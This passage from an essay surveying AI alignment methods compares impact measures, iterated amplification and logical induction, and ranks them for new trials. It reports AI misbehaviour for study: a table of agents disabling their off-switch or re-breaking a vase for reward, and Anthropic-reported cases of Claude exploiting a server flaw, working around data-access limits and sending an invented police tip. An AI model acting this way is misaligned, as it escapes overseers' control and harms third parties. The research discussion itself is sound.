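The auxiliary goals can be meaningless, and Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated ones were enough. Across five grid worlds, an ordinary agent caused the unwanted side effect in three, while the full method got the best outcome in all five. But this result depended on the baseline, the imagined situation the agent compares its actions with.

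| Baseline | Bad behaviour that it can encourage |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent stops a moving pallet that was none of its business, because any change counts against it |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase on a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| Doing nothing for the current step only | The agent disables its off-switch, because the shutdown it prevents is more than one step away |

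Turner and colleagues fixed the last problem by letting the agent compare outcomes up to nine steps ahead. This requires an accurate model of the world, which is easy to build when the world is a grid.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limits of the original method. It requires computing the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it does not guarantee a limit on how often harm occurs. There was also little demand for the method while most AI systems only wrote text.

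There is now demand for alignment ideas like these. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, including running commands on a server through a software flaw and working around limits on data access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, though the known cases had minimal effects. In one case, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), the model sent an invented tip to the police. Anthropic had already identified "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as an alignment problem in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after earlier and more serious incidents.

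It is less clear that the 2019 penalty would have stopped these actions. A false police tip wastes other people's time but hardly changes what the agent can do afterwards, so the penalty would probably be small. The method protects the agent's options, which are a good stand-in for human interests only when the same damage harms both.

Overman and Bayati avoid this problem by replacing the auxiliary goals with overseers, such as smaller language models, that score each action in any way the designer likes. The penalty is still the total difference from a baseline action. After each step, the system adjusts its strength:

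λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the tolerated rate of harmful actions. With η = 0.1 and α = 10%, a harmful action (loss 1) raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one (loss 0) lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level when one action in ten is harmful.

The test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for problems such as harm and dishonesty. The figures are averages over ten runs of one game.

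| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, violations fell by about 40% and reward did not fall. In a second test, on software repairs, the share of sabotaged code also stayed close to each target, but the agent solved fewer problems than without the penalty.

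The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action judged to have the fewest violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also playing the games, made these judgements in separate calls. A system that can pick out the safest action has already solved much of the problem. Adjusting λ also relies on someone noticing each harmful action soon afterwards. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a baseline is hard to specify in some domains, and that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

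Language models have thus removed the need to compute Q for every auxiliary goal, but the baseline problem remains, because doing nothing may be the harmful choice for an agent with a half-finished payment. An easy test would be to replay recorded incidents on copies of the websites and compare the penalty with a plain monitor, a model that predicts whether the user would approve of each action. The penalty would be less appealing if the monitor blocked as many bad actions while interrupting useful work less often, or if the penalty ranked actions differently under each reasonable baseline.

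### Iterated amplification

Neither of these methods helps much when a task is too hard for a person to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that a person could supervise such a task by splitting it into questions for copies of the AI system in training to answer. To compare two plans for a city's public transport, for example, the person might ask separate questions about costs, usefulness and risks, then decide how to weigh the answers.

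The training loop has four parts, which run at the same time:

1. A person H receives a question, asks the current model X several smaller questions and combines its replies into an answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions together.
4. X learns to give those combined answers directly, in a single step.

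In one test, the task was to find where an item x ends up after up to 63 repetitions of a fixed shuffle σ of 64 items. The expert H can look up the result of one shuffle and splits longer sequences using the rule σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). H and the model X first work out two shuffles together by looking up one shuffle twice. Once X has learned to do two in a single step, they can work out four together, and X then learns to do four. X learns to handle long sequences this way without anyone supplying the correct answers for them.

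The method solved all five toy tasks, at worst modestly slower than training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a problem per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting, so the experiments could not show whether people can split real problems, a limitation Christiano and colleagues stated explicitly. Preference training then produced useful assistants on tasks that people could judge without splitting them, so researchers had less reason to test whether people could do the splitting.

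Splitting a question into smaller ones can also multiply mistakes. Suppose each answer depends on two smaller ones, both have to be right, and mistakes are independent. If 99% of the simplest answers are right, the chance that the original question is answered correctly after six levels of splitting is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. A person who notices inconsistent replies can do better, as can a model that learns a more reliable shortcut.

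Early evidence from language models was encouraging. Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, found that GPT-3's results improved by 24% when people split hard questions by hand. More recent results are mixed. *DAR* (2026), a study of reasoning about rules, compared models working alone with models that could delegate parts of a task to copies of themselves.

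| Task | GPT-5.1 alone | GPT-5.1 with delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Airline rules | 86.3% | 12.5% |
| Legal rules, numerical answers | 69.2% | 11.4% |
| Legal rules, yes or no | 70.0% | 68.3% |

Delegating hurt the strongest models most, while Qwen3-Coder, a weaker one, improved from 59.1% to 69.7% on the yes-or-no task. The steep falls may partly reflect the delegation software used, and no model had been trained on the combined answers. Still, iterated amplification works only while a person with several copies of a model does better than one copy alone. GPT-3 often could not manage several steps by itself, but a model that can consider the whole problem at once gains less from splitting it and loses more context.

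*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a more worrying result about oversight. In its experiment, delegation helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. Splitting the task into smaller questions brought out what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The method relies on people applying their judgement when they split a task, and the purpose of the task was lost at that step.

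Current models remove two practical obstacles. X no longer starts with random answers, and a language model can probably act as H′ after reading instructions and a few examples. But the decisive obstacle, splitting a task without losing its purpose, remains for some of the most important tasks.

The first test needs no training. Researchers could compare one copy of a model with a non-expert who directs several copies, giving both the same total computation. The questions should have known answers but be too hard for a non-expert alone, and should include transcripts with hidden deception. If the team did better, one round of training would show whether the model can learn to reproduce the improvement on its own. If the team did worse on most kinds of task, even after practice at splitting them up, the method's central assumption would be seriously in doubt. It would also count against the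 method if repeated training made the answers more consistent but no more accurate.

### Agent foundations and logical induction

Researchers in agent foundations look for definitions that hold for systems of any ability, and logical induction is one of the field's best-known results. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It therefore gives a provable statement probability 1 however long the proof is, so it cannot describe a mathematician or machine still looking for the proof.

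*Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats such a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. In the version by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Pₙ(φ), the reasoner's probability for φ on day n, is the price at which anyone can buy or sell that share. If a trader buys Tᵢ(φ) shares on day i, the profit in a possible world W is

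Σ Tᵢ(φ) · (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ))

The sum runs over all sentences and all days up to n, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in that world and 0 if not. A world is possible on day n if, under simple rules for words such as "and" and "not", it does not contradict anything proved by that day. A trader exploits the market if these profits never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit over time. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader whose program runs in polynomial time (time limited by a fixed power of n) can exploit the market.

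A market could trade shares in the claims that the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and later such digits of π are 7. If the price of each share stayed at 50 cents and one of these digits in ten turned out to be 7, a trader could keep selling shares for ever and gain an average of 40 cents on each once the digits were known. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, even for digits nobody has had time to compute. The same criterion implies that the reasoner learns other patterns long before it can prove them, and that it eventually has accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes.

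*Logical Induction* includes an algorithm that meets the criterion, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and the theory contained nothing engineers could build into a language model. The institute's later pessimism about alignment as a whole reduced interest further.

AI systems now prove major open theorems, but this may not transform agent foundations, which seems to have lacked good definitions more than proofs. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers a simpler market, in which a share pays only once someone proves its sentence. If a sentence can be neither proved nor disproved, shares in it and in its negation would both be worthless, so the two probabilities would add up to 0 instead of 1. Prices would measure how likely a sentence is to be provable, not how likely it is to be true. The definition based on possible worlds avoids this problem.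 An automated prover could have derived the consequences of either definition, but someone had to see which one described belief.

Fast proofs can still help indirectly. If a definition has an absurd consequence, a prover might find it in an afternoon, so researchers could try many more definitions. They could test this with little effort on an open problem, such as what it means for a system that rewrites itself to keep its goal. They would list the properties they want, have AI systems propose definitions, and ask for a checked proof or a counterexample for each property.

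Researchers could also run a test on real language models by asking for the probabilities of thousands of mathematical statements, giving the models increasing time to think, and letting simple programs bet against their answers. But no finite record of bets can violate the criterion, because it concerns profits over unlimited time. For the theory to be testable, researchers would have to derive a narrower prediction from it, such as which betting strategies stop working first. If a few years of plentiful proofs led to no such prediction and no constraint on how to design a system, that would be good evidence that the approach does not connect with the AI systems people build.

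### An order for new trials

| Question | Assistance games | Impact measures | Iterated amplification | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An assistant that is unsure of the goal will learn it from the user | Keeping other options open limits the harm from a wrong goal | People can supervise very hard tasks by splitting them | Exact definitions can make powerful systems predictable |
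| Why interest fell | Only toy games were solvable, and preference training worked | It worked only on grids, and few AI systems acted in the world | Nobody showed that real tasks split well, and simpler training sufficed | It gave engineers little to use, and its pioneers lost hope |
| Decisive obstacle | Solving large games | Measuring impact against a sensible baseline | Splitting a task without losing its purpose | Finding the right definitions |
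| Has it gone? | Yes in one large game, not in general | Half: models can score actions, but the baseline is unsolved | Not for detecting deception | No, though provers can test definitions faster |
| Cheapest test | A coding assistant with hidden goals | Recorded web incidents, compared with a plain monitor | A non-expert with several copies against one copy | AI-proposed definitions with proofs or counterexamples |
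| Result against it | No gain over preference training with real users | The plain monitor does as well | The team loses at equal computation | No testable prediction despite plentiful proofs |

Assistance games deserve the first new trial. Their main obstacle has changed the most, the code and a design for the next experiment exist, and a failure would be informative. Impact measures come second because agents already cause the kind of harm these measures address, and the test needs only recorded incidents, although a plain monitor may well work better. Iterated amplification comes third. It would be the most valuable if it worked, since only it is aimed directly at tasks that people cannot judge, but the latest evidence is against it where oversight matters. Its first test needs so few resources that it could run alongside the others. Agent foundations comes last because its decisive obstacle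 has changed the least. Even assistance games are unlikely to be revived, since most shelved methods probably never are.

A critic could fairly object that this order favours ideas that are easy to test, which is Wentworth's complaint about the whole field. Logical induction is last partly because no short experiment can refute it, which is not evidence about whether it is true. Assistance games are first partly because a better coding assistant would sell, so companies may run that trial without any help. The objection is right about funding, so a funder who wants to change what happens should give assistance games less weight than the table suggests, and might reasonably pay a few mathematicians to keep working on definitions that no company will buy. It is a weaker guide to which experiment to run next, because an engineer with a free month can learn something from the coding assistant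 and very little from the market for digits of π.
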